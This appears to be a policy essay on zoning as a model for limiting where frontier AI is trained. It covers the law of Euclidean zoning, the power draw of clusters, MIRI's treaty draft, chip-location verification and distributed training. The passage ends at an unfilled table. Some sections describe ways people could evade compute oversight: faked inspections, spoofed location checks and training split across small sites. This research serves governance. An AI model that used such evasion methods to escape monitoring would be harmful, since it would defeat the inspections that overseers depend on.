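# Zoning as a Model for Limits on Where Frontier AI Is Trained

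## How zoning works and what an AI training cluster is

Zoning is the branch of American local law that determines which land uses are allowed where. A zoning code divides a city or county into districts, lists the uses allowed in each, and sets dimensional rules such as building heights and setbacks, which are minimum distances between a building and a property line, road or home. Local governments have used zoning for a century to keep factories away from houses, and in 2026 many are applying it to data centres. Some of those data centres hold all or part of a frontier training cluster, a large set of linked AI chips on which a company trains its most capable models. A location limit is a rule on where a company may build or run such a cluster, as distinct from a cap on the cluster's size or a licence for its operator. Zoning is the obvious model for a location limit, and how well it fits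 depends on what zoning does and what a cluster physically is.

### The legal machinery

Zoning rests on the police power, a state's inherent authority to make laws that protect public health, safety, morals and general welfare. The federal government has no general power of this kind. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local restrictions on data centres and energy projects, explains that states delegate part of this power to cities, towns and counties through enabling statutes, and that a local rule is void unless a valid statute or grant of self-government authorises it.

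The laws that authorize zoning in all fifty states descend, directly or through later revisions, from one pamphlet, the Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926). A committee appointed by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, had circulated a first version in 1922. In September 1921, 48 cities and towns had zoning ordinances. By January 1926 at least 425 did, and they held more than half the country's urban population. The act lets a local legislature regulate the size, location and use of buildings and draw whatever districts it thinks best. The rules must treat all buildings of the same class alike within a district but may differ between districts, which the drafters called the essence of zoning. The purposes they listed include safety from fire, less congested streets, light and air, and adequate water, sewers and schools, all of which concern a building's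 effects on its surroundings.

In practice, a zoning code consists of a map and a table. The map puts every parcel in a district. The table shows whether each district allows a use by right (with no discretionary decision, provided the project meets the written standards), allows it only with a special permit, or prohibits it. An elected board, such as a city council or its county equivalent, adopts the code and any changes to it. An appointed planning commission studies proposals and makes recommendations. A board of adjustment, which has five members in the model act, hears appeals against zoning staff's decisions and grants exceptions.

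States differ in how far they let local governments act without express statutory authority. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the state has granted expressly or by necessary implication, plus those essential to its purposes. Under home rule, it may act unless the state has forbidden it. Bommarito counts about 31 states that apply Dillon's Rule in some form. Many states give home rule to cities but not to counties or townships. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, concluded, for example, that state law gave it no power to pause applications, so it ended by-right approval of data centres instead.

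### Euclid and the pig in the parlour

The constitutional basis for zoning in the United States is the Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Company* (1926). Euclid, Ohio, was a village of between 5,000 and 10,000 people on the edge of Cleveland, and most of its land was still farmland or open ground. In November 1922 its council adopted an ordinance with six classes of use district, from single-family houses to heavy industry, junkyards and sewage plants. The classes were cumulative, so an owner could build a house in the factory district but not a factory among the houses. The ordinance banned a seventh class of uses from the entire village.

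Ambler Realty owned 68 vacant acres between Euclid Avenue and a railway, and was waiting for industry to spread there from Cleveland. The ordinance allowed factories on most of the tract but barred factories and shops from a deep strip along the avenue. The company said the land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry and no more than $2,500 for housing. Without ever applying for a permit, Ambler challenged the entire ordinance as a deprivation of property without due process of law.

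Justice George Sutherland's majority opinion drew on nuisance law, the common-law rule against using one's property to injure the neighbours. He reasoned that whether a building offends depends on its surroundings, because a nuisance may be "merely a right thing in the wrong place", such as a pig in the parlour instead of the barnyard. The ordinance would keep out harmless factories along with offensive ones, but the Court accepted this because a law may include a reasonable margin so that officials can enforce it. The Court also held that if the validity of a zoning classification is "fairly debatable", the legislature's judgment stands. To win, an owner has to show that the rule is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to health, safety, morals or the general welfare. Three justices dissented.

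The Court judged only the ordinance as a whole and left owners free to prove later that some provision was arbitrary as applied to their own land. Ambler had also complained that the village was pushing industry onto worse sites elsewhere. Sutherland replied that Euclid was a separate municipality with authority to govern itself, but he allowed that there might be cases where the general public interest so far outweighed the municipality's interest that the municipality could not block the use. That reservation has some weight when a whole country wants or fears a particular land use.

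Nuisance reasoning works very well for the noise of a cooling fan, but much less well for the danger from what a trained model can do, because moving the cluster does not change the model.

### Four routes to approval

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in an imaginary county. Most local governments class data centres as industry, according to *Data centers are here, and more are coming* (Gordon, 2026), an article for the planning group Smart Growth America. As late as October 2025, relatively few zoning codes had explicit rules for them. Fairfax County, Virginia, had such rules, and the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* sets them out. Suppose the imaginary county has copied Fairfax's rules.

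The company first proposes a 70,000-square-foot building in an industrial district. This is below the county's 80,000-square-foot threshold, so the project can go ahead by right. A zoning official checks the plans against the written standards: the building must be at least 200 feet from homes and residential districts, outdoor cooling and backup equipment must be even further away, and the application must include a noise study. If the plans comply, the official has to approve them, even if neighbours object.

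No frontier cluster would fit in that building. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, one of the eight planned computer buildings is 484,960 square feet, according to a blueprint cited by the research institute Epoch AI. That is about six times the Fairfax threshold. To build on that scale, the company needs a conditional use permit, which some codes call a special use permit or special exception. The permit is granted case by case, after a hearing, for a use that the code lists as possible in the district. Under the Department of Commerce model, the board of adjustment decides whether the project accords with the ordinance's general purpose and any specific rules in it. Many codes now give the decision to the elected board. Either body may attach conditions, and either has a good deal of discretion because the test is so loose.

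A variance is permission to depart from a rule. If a stream cuts across the company's lot and the only buildable ground lies 180 feet from a house, the company can ask the board of adjustment to relax the 200-foot setback. Under the model act, it must show that, because of special conditions, literal enforcement would cause unnecessary hardship, and that the variance would respect the spirit of the ordinance and the public interest. In principle, wanting a bigger or more profitable building does not count as hardship. Four of the board's five members must agree to the variance.

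If the company has bought farmland where the table does not list data centres, it needs a rezoning, a legislative decision that moves the land from one district to another. The elected board decides after a public hearing, for which the model act requires at least 15 days' notice, and it may vote as it thinks best for the community. A court would then ask only whether the choice was fairly debatable. An ordinary majority is enough unless the owners of 20 per cent of the affected land, or of the land directly behind or opposite it, sign a protest. The change then needs the votes of three-fourths of all the board's members, which on a board of seven means six votes instead of four.

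### The cluster on the ground

Most older data centres draw one or two megawatts or less, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). The largest AI sites draw several hundred times as much. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them through satellite images and permits, and in late November 2026 it ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 megawatts of IT power (the capacity that serves the computers themselves) and computing capacity equal to about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, a unit used to compare sites with different hardware. About 80 per cent of the time, the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,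 2026*.

The second-largest campus by power is near New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and the AI company Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates its power at 1,037 megawatts, its computing capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $39.3 billion. Eighteen buildings are running, and Epoch expects fourteen more by early 2028. The chips are Amazon's own Trainium2, each weaker than an H100. The first seven buildings held nearly 500,000 of them, equal to about 300,000 H100s. Crews began clearing the land in February 2024, and those seven buildings were running by June 2025. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the site covers 1,200 acres, more than seventeen times the size of the tract that Ambler Realty fought over.

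Cooling and other overheads add to IT power. By default, Epoch adds about a fifth for companies such as Amazon and Google, and two-fifths for most others. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A load of this size needs high-voltage lines and its own substations, which step the voltage down for use on site; one is under construction beside New Carlisle's next group of buildings. Diesel generators provide backup during power cuts. Colossus 2 has batteries and natural gas turbines, and the turbines are across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have put them there because it expected faster approval. The parts of a cluster can therefore be in different jurisdictions.

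Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. New Carlisle cools its halls directly with air. Colossus 2 uses chillers and long arrays of large fans; by September 2025 it had 121 chillers in place, enough to cool only about 200 megawatts. Other sites evaporate water. *Informational Primer and County Considerations*, a guide from the National Association of Counties (NACo), says water use ranges from minimal to substantial depending on the design. Fans and pumps run day and night, and their steady hum is the noise neighbours most often hear.

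Computer halls take up little of the land. At Abilene they cover about a tenth of a 3.5-square-kilometre campus (some 865 acres), by Epoch AI's measurements; much of the rest holds power and cooling equipment or lies open. The original Colossus site in Memphis covers less than 100 acres, while Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers about 2,700. Once construction ends, few people work at such sites beyond occasional maintenance, according to Gordon, who argues that data centres function as energy infrastructure even though they look like warehouses. Zoning codes that regulate industry by its lorries, shifts and working hours therefore fail to address most of a data centre's effects on its neighbours.

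### Training a model and serving it

Training is the process that produces a model. Thousands of chips process an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, exchanging results as they go. A large run takes weeks or months. The chips need very fast links to one another but almost no contact with the public, because no users are waiting for responses during training. The finished model is a set of files, which the company can copy to any other site.

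Distance can matter for inference, which means computing a model's answers for users. A signal in optical fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to cover 4,000 kilometres. Someone waiting for a chatbot to write an essay will not notice that delay, but a live voice conversation or a vehicle control system can tolerate less. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* accordingly links training to large, dense campuses and inference to sites in or near cities, and McKinsey expects inference to take more than half of all AI computing by 2030. This split is still mostly a forecast. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, describes virtually all AI computing, including inference, as running in centralised data centres.

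A company that meets resistance in one county can therefore move a training cluster to another county or state with little effect on its users. Its choice of site is limited mainly by the supply of electricity, land and fibre connections, and many new sites are near existing power lines and fibre. A cluster can also change what it is used for. The sites in Epoch AI's database may experiment on, train or serve models, and an operator can divide a campus among several jobs and customers in the same buildings.

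## What a limit on where AI is trained would be for

Proposals for restraining AI often conflate location limits with compute caps, operator licences and export controls, although each restricts something different. For Amazon's campus in Indiana, a location limit would determine only whether the cluster may be located and run on that site. A compute cap would restrict the number of chips there, or the amount of calculation in any one training run, and would apply equally if the campus were in Texas. An operator licence would apply to the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched how licensing might develop through stages in which companies first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval before they start. An export control restricts which countries the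 chips may go to. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had cleared three such bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. One would stop Nvidia selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Export controls do restrict location, but only very coarsely, since a buyer in a permitted country can put the chips wherever it likes.

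A location limit so strict that it leaves hardly any lawful sites also works as a cap on training. That effect may be a defect or the intended result, depending on whether the limit is meant to protect nearby residents, make clusters easier to secure and inspect, or slow AI development by making sites scarce.

### Protecting the neighbours

A rule to protect neighbours makes sense only if the harm weakens with distance and moving the cluster would remove the harm rather than shift it to other people. Both conditions hold for fan noise, provided nobody is near the new site. They hold less well for electricity, because a grid serves a whole region and the strain on it extends beyond the county where the cluster sits. This reason for a rule does not depend on any view about AI, so it would apply equally to a cryptocurrency mine with the same fans and the same demand for water.

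The restrictions local governments have adopted look like rules of this kind. In April 2026 the board of Champaign County imposed a year-long moratorium in response to residents' concerns about energy and water, according to *Beyond PUE* (2026), a proposal for auditing data centres' local effects. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), which draws on Bommarito's inventory, counted 617 dated local restrictions that name data centres, up to October 2026, and identified 445 counties with restrictions.

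Judging by the rules that researchers have described, no enacted siting rule appears to have frontier AI risk as its stated purpose, though one of the 617 could include it in a preamble. A council member who fears AI can vote for a moratorium that mentions only water. But the stated purpose still matters, because a company can answer that objection by finding another source of water.

### Gathering clusters where inspectors can reach them

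Security and inspection rest on different assumptions. Frontier training must need more chips in one place than anyone can easily hide. Inspectors must be able to establish what is in a building and what it is being used for. The chips outside the known buildings must be too few for a dangerous training run. If these conditions hold, the location of the buildings hardly matters, as long as inspectors know about them and can get in.

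The most detailed plan of this sort comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, though they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

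The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs don't. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that predate the agreement. These limits are low enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

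Under a separate hardware threshold, any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second when they use a low-precision number format and run at half their theoretical speed. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Somebody with the largest permitted undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range in about a week, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. Colossus 2 has more than 90,000 times that capacity. If all its chips could work on one run at the same efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven minutes.

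Scher and colleagues would gather AI chips into declared facilities because inspectors can watch a few sites more easily than many, and governments can disable them more easily if a country breaks the agreement. Their draft would give governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, list its chips in a register and move them into these facilities. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the coalition's technical body could tell it to move its chips into fewer.

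American and Chinese inspectors would work at the sites, and both would have to approve any run in the monitored range in writing before it could begin. The technical body would coordinate the monitoring and could order a pause. An executive council, on which the United States and China would initially hold the only seats, would have to approve short-notice inspections for suspected cheating. Counties and cities would have no role in this process.

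The draft is surprisingly loose about location. Large data centres may stay where they are, under private ownership. Only the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. The drafters considered requiring data centres to be far from cities but decided against it, partly because they expect a government could shut one down without much damage to its surroundings. For the United States, they suggest using eminent domain, under which the government takes property for public purposes and pays for it, rather than the police power that supports zoning. The draft in effect creates one district, made up of every site the coalition knows about, and forbids large clusters everywhere else.

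### Checking where the chips are

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. The difficulty is getting governments and companies to let inspectors in.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for machines already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper therefore advises inspectors to check that the equipment works,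 look for tampered labels and verify the identity of whoever is showing them round. It still rates site visits as highly effective, but too costly to be routine.

Video inspection is cheaper, but a company could fake the feed, so the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. Another option is to pick a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would not disrupt operations much, since engineers already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 chips, they replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

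Remote checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through fibre at 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the message left puts the chip at most about 100 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a fast reply puts the chip near the server, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because whoever controls the machine can add delay. A thief who extracted the key could also answer from somewhere else, and the method cannot find a chip that is switched off.

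Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for an industry of this size. People disagree about whether it can work at scale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some means of tracking exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review* in which one of the bill's sponsors said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia, a member of the association, did not comment.

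A remote check that locates a chip to within 100 kilometres is more useful to a national government than to a county. A national government can use it to find out whether chips are still in an approved country. The check is too imprecise to tell one zoning district from the next, but a county has little need of it because the county has building plans and can send an inspector.

Knowing where every chip is would not show what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems and describes six ways of tackling them: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get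 round the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers have done much more work on them.

Enforcing a limit would also require finding undeclared sites. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on inspecting known facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. For AI, monitoring electricity use could help. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less at night, so such a cluster on its own meter would stand out. In British Columbia, the electricity company used meters and power-line monitors to find illegal cannabis farms with similar loads, and cut power theft by more than 80 per cent. Clusters on the premises of a much larger electricity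 user would be harder to find, and some would be found only through visits. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 that the US federal workplace safety agency makes each year. The analysis does not cover clusters that generate their own power.

Gathering the big clusters is the easy part of the plan. Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Most of the work of enforcing a 16-chip limit would be in ordinary commercial buildings that no zoning map links to AI.

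### Special Compute Zones

Choosing places for AI can also serve people who want more of it sooner. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the federal government pick regions for clusters of at least five gigawatts, about four times the IT power of Colossus 2. Candidates include existing nuclear sites, coal plants near retirement, and federal land, where local governments have limited control. Inside the zones, the government would shorten or waive environmental reviews, lend money for new kinds of power plant, and use the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for turbines and transformers.

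In exchange, companies would have to protect their models against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The government would help by screening staff, testing defences and guarding shipments of equipment. Fist argues that companies in a race underinvest in security because it slows them down, but that a company would not fall behind its rivals if better security got it permits and power sooner.

Fist and the MIRI researchers both want the largest clusters in known and well-guarded places, but Fist wants to stop an adversary from stealing a powerful model, while the MIRI researchers want to stop anyone from making one. Concentration suits both aims because it doesn't by itself determine how much AI companies build. The zones could also leave neighbours worse off, since much of their speed comes from cutting back the reviews and local controls that give neighbours a say.

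### Scarcity as a brake

Some people who worry about advanced AI have wondered whether local opposition could slow it down. Even a delay would help if safety research needs time. The idea appeals because the opposition already exists, and *Beyond PUE* puts the value of the projects it helped delay or cancel in 2025 at $156 billion. Counties already have the legal power they need, without a new federal statute or international treaty. A farmer worried about a well and a researcher worried about extinction can vote for the same moratorium even if they agree on nothing else.

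A limit on where AI is trained would work only if a shortage of sites held back AI development and a project refused by one county couldn't move to another. The obvious objection is that frontier developers could outbid others for scarce sites, much as rising rents push out the poorest tenants first when housing is scarce. Universities and small cloud companies would feel the shortage long before Amazon did. Land is a tiny part of a frontier developer's costs. Even at $100,000 an acre, a deliberately high figure, the 1,200 acres at New Carlisle would cost $120 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the campus's estimated $39.3 billion capital cost.

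This is right about prices but less so about prohibitions, because a higher bid for the land does not change a county's ban on data centres. But the company needs only one willing county. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and about 14 per cent of them are on the list of 445. Many of the rest lack the power or the land, so the real choice is much narrower, but it would have to be very narrow before money stopped helping the company. The related objection that almost any large building can house servers fails for frontier training, because an ordinary warehouse has nothing like the electricity supply or cooling for hundreds of megawatts.

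A movement strong enough to close every county also probably wouldn't need zoning, since it could presumably win a direct limit on AI. Supporters of the local route can answer that far more people will turn out against a noisy neighbour than against a training run. That is probably true, but those people may drop their opposition once the company has fixed the noise, which makes them an unreliable check on AI training.

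A freeze on new sites also would not stop existing ones from producing more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If that continued for two years with no new construction, today's clusters could produce models that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware, but a county board has no power to restrict research.

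### Moving abroad or spreading out

A developer that ran out of American sites could look abroad. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent in late 2025, so for now moving abroad would be a large undertaking for most of the industry. How much could move depends largely on export controls. A county's refusal may send a cluster to another country if the developer can export the chips; otherwise the developer has to keep looking in the United States. MIRI answers a similar objection to its treaty by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter countries that stayed outside, but a coalition of counties would control none of these. If counties succeeded in keeping clusters out, inspection might even become harder, because American inspectors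 can't inspect a cluster overseas unless the host country lets them in.

The other way to avoid the limit is to spread one training run over several sites. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) describes a method called DiLoCo that makes this easier because chips at different sites no longer have to exchange results at every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends a summary of what has changed to a central computer. The computer averages the summaries and sends the result back, and the sites continue training from there. If they synchronise every 50 steps instead of every step, they communicate a fiftieth as often.

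It is uncertain how well this works at frontier scale. A later version of the method trained a model with 12 billion parameters (its internal numbers) across four regions of the United States. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model matched the quality of one trained at a single site, over links of only two to five gigabits a second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the largest published run of the DiLoCo type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Reddy's experiments are small simulations, and they do not establish how accurately the sites must exchange updates late in a language model's training.

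Companies that operate openly do not have to go to such extremes, because they can link a handful of very large campuses with fast fibre. Rahman cites a 2025 analysis that found it technically feasible to join 23 large data centres, drawing ten gigawatts in total, with 4,800 kilometres of cable. The sites would still be very large, averaging about 435 megawatts, and each would need its own land and permits. Spreading out would give more local governments a say, but it would also let the company choose the 23 places that objected least, so no single refusal would decide whether the run went ahead.

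Inspection is harder when training is spread across much smaller sites. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds with clusters too small to require registration, though at greater cost. In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extended the treaty's definition of a covered cluster to any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the basic method, each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, so limiting a site's memory limits the size of the model it can help train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training methods keep improving, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. Scher and Thiergart had already recommended relying more on tracking chips than on finding data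 centres, partly because many data centres can act as one and partly because only a few companies make the chips.

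## Defining the use: can a zoning code single out AI training?

Zoning officials apply rules to the uses listed in a code. If the code doesn't list data centres, officials have to decide which listed use comes closest. A county that wanted to limit where companies train frontier AI models would need to list a use that covered training clusters but not data centres that host websites.

Bommarito found that 58.9 per cent of 348 local moratorium texts did not define the use they restricted. Another 19.5 per cent described what the facility does, 14.1 per cent grouped several related uses, and 7.5 per cent set a minimum size. About a sixth of the texts concerned solar, wind or battery projects, so the figures for data centres alone may differ. Without a definition, a developer can argue that its building is a "server farm" and therefore outside a halt on data centres. New Orleans tried to prevent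 this by also covering server farms, cryptocurrency mines and other buildings that mainly house computing equipment. About a fifth of the texts mention AI computing, but adding AI to a list of covered uses broadens a rule without separating AI from other computing.

### A data centre among the laundromats

The zoning ordinance in Franklin, Kentucky, had no entry for data centres. In August 2025 a lawyer for the developers of a proposed data centre sent the city an amendment that would have made data centres and on-site power plants permitted uses on heavy industrial land. The elected city commission backed it 4–1, but the planning commission unanimously rejected it in October. The planning commission then said in a letter that any such project should need a conditional use permit, so that the city could set controls on construction and operation. About twelve days later the developers applied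 to build a "data storage and service center with power manufacturing". In March 2026 the planning commission approved their preliminary plan as a permitted use, although the ordinance had not changed.

This account comes from Franklin Citizens for Responsible Development's *Complaint, Appeal, and Petition for Declaration of Rights* (2026), which presents one side of a lawsuit. WEKU (2026), a public radio station, also reported the October refusal. In *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium*, Ramlagan (2026) quotes Ashley Wilmes, director of the Kentucky Resources Council, as saying that the project came in as a "service establishment", a category she said was meant for laundromats and hair salons. One of the opponents' lawyers used to direct the council and still works with it.

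The planning commission's lawyer and the city's planning director advised that the data center's preliminary development plan met the legal standard, according to The Daily News' *Data center preliminary development plan gets approval from Franklin Planning/Zoning* (2026). The commission tied 2–2 on a motion to deny the plan and approved it 4–0 only after the developers accepted a cap on water use, monthly progress meetings and a ban on selling power to the local utility.

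The opponents argue that a use missing from the code is not allowed anywhere. The planning commission in effect treated the project as a use the code already allowed. *A Kentucky law meant to increase housing* (Niemeyer, 2026) reported in August that the judge had yet to decide whether the opponents could sue, because a 2025 state law limits such suits to people who own land in the same type of zone. The surrounding county had passed its own ordinance, which confines such facilities to heavy industrial land and requires a conditional use permit. The developer sued over that ordinance as well, arguing that the county cannot zone land inside the city, according to WNKY's *Data center developer sues Simpson County over zoning authority*.

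Virginia's legislature considered two bills to change how local governments zone data centres. According to WYDaily (2026), Senator Danica Roem argued that the data centres companies now build for AI are an industrial use and that local governments should class them as one. As Roem introduced it, *Senate Bill No. 94* (2026) tied data centre approvals to industrially zoned land. A House bill, *Data centers; industrial zoning* (2026), would have required local governments with existing data centre rules to classify data centres as industrial and reconsider where they allowed them by right.

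Neither requirement became law. The statute that took effect in July, the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026), requires applicants for the largest projects to study noise at nearby homes and schools, and expressly leaves local zoning authority intact. Roem called the statute "the bare minimum", according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center bills dominated this year's General Assembly. Here's what passed* (2026).

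Classifying data centres as industrial would have kept many of them away from houses. It would not have settled the Franklin dispute, because that land was already zoned for heavy industry. It might have helped the developers, who would no longer have had to argue that a data centre belonged there.

### Counting every data centre, or measuring the floor

The broadest definition covers any data centre. The Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), a Maryland bill, defines one as a building or group of buildings that houses computers, servers and storage to handle digital data, and sets no minimum size. The county had previously treated data centres as communications facilities, which were allowed in any zone if they had a conditional use permit. The bill would allow them only in industrial zones.

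An official can apply the Maryland definition from the building plans or a short visit, and a developer can't avoid it by building smaller. But it covers much more than AI. DeKalb County, Georgia, has two data centres, one of 3,350 square feet that opened in 2010 and one of 88,000 square feet. The definition would cover both, along with Colossus 2. Two Ohio communities in Bommarito's survey instead used a standard industry code, which is precise but puts AI computing in the same class as web hosting.

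Floor area is easy to check, since it is on every building plan. DeKalb County's *Application of the Director of Planning and Sustainability to amend Chapter 27* (2026) proposes tiers based on it. In industrial districts, a company could build a "minor" data centre (under 20,000 square feet) or a "medium" one (up to 99,999) by right. A "major" one, or a "campus" of at least 500,000 square feet, would generally need a special permit. The draft counts adjoining buildings together, even if the company builds them in phases, which makes it harder to stay under a threshold by splitting up a project. It also counts outdoor electrical and mechanical yards.

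The tiers still leave gaps. A minor data centre by definition has no substation, so a 15,000-square-foot site with its own substation fits none of them, and a small, densely packed AI hall might be just such a site. Starke County, Indiana, set its threshold for a "hyperscale" project at 5,000 square feet, and Bommarito notes that a developer can avoid such a threshold by building 4,999.

Louisville, Kentucky, has considered banning data centres above 500,000 square feet and requiring conditional use permits for smaller ones. Wilmes objects that floor area does not measure how intensively a company uses the building. The Stargate Abilene building shown in blueprints is just under 485,000 square feet, so Louisville's ban would not cover it if the city counted buildings separately. The ban would cover a hall of ordinary, lightly loaded servers that exceeded 500,000 square feet.

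### Measuring electricity

Electrical demand is a better guide to how much computing a building can do. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) proposed a one-year moratorium using a definition from a new Florida law. The definition covers sites with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 megawatts, averaged over the busiest 15 minutes. Of the ten other Florida governments in the county's survey, three also set the threshold at 50 megawatts, Bay County chose 5, Pasco County chose 2.5, and five set no electrical threshold. Elsewhere, Bommarito found a 2-megawatt threshold in Clay County, North Carolina, and a 20-megawatt threshold in a New York state bill.

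Officials can check a site's power demand because a company that wants tens of megawatts from the grid has to arrange it with a utility. DeKalb's draft requires written confirmation from the utility, a forecast of the site's daily load and an annual compliance report. Virginia's new law makes the utility describe the substations and transmission voltage the project will need. Once the site is running, a meter shows whether the forecast was right. Montgomery County's sponsors say energy use is a state matter beyond the zoning ordinance, but a code can use demand to classify buildings without limiting how much power they consume.

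The exact wording of these laws greatly affects which sites they cover. *Virginia's July 1 Zoning Changes Already Bind Fairfax County* (Gregg 2026) points out that Virginia's law applies if the applicant reasonably expects, when filing, to need 100 megawatts or more. The law counts only power from a retail utility, so a campus with its own gas turbines could use several hundred megawatts and stay below the threshold. It also exempts expansions of less than 100 megawatts at approved sites and has no rule for adding successive expansions together. Florida's definition adds up the load of all tenants at one location, so a landlord cannot divide it on paper, but it does not add up one company's load across several locations.

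A definition based on electricity use excludes small server rooms and covers every frontier campus that buys its power from the grid, but it also covers large sites that have nothing to do with frontier training. A 50-megawatt data centre might be used to train a model, run a chatbot, stream films or mine cryptocurrency, and the utility's forms would not show which.

### Measuring the computation

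A code could instead define the use by the calculation itself, for example as a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law. Of the four definitions, this is the closest to what people who fear advanced AI want to limit, and it would exclude film streaming and small models. But a zoning official cannot see a training run, and building plans do not show one because the company chooses its runs after the building opens. The official would have to trust the company's logs or use monitoring methods that are not yet reliable. A company could also begin a run in one county and finish it in another, so the code would have to count work done outside the county.

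A county might therefore use electricity as a rough substitute. It could, for example, set a limit of 25 megawatts, which is within the range that governments have used. This example assumes a building full of H100s, each taking 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead. Parshall's figure for a 16-chip cluster works out to slightly more, about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit number format. The example assumes that it averages 40 per cent of that, a little below the 50 per cent that Scher and colleagues use.

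At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 25,000 kilowatts can power about 17,900 chips. Together they perform 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 140,000 seconds, or 39 hours. The other rows below use the same method.

| Electrical load | Where the figure comes from | H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
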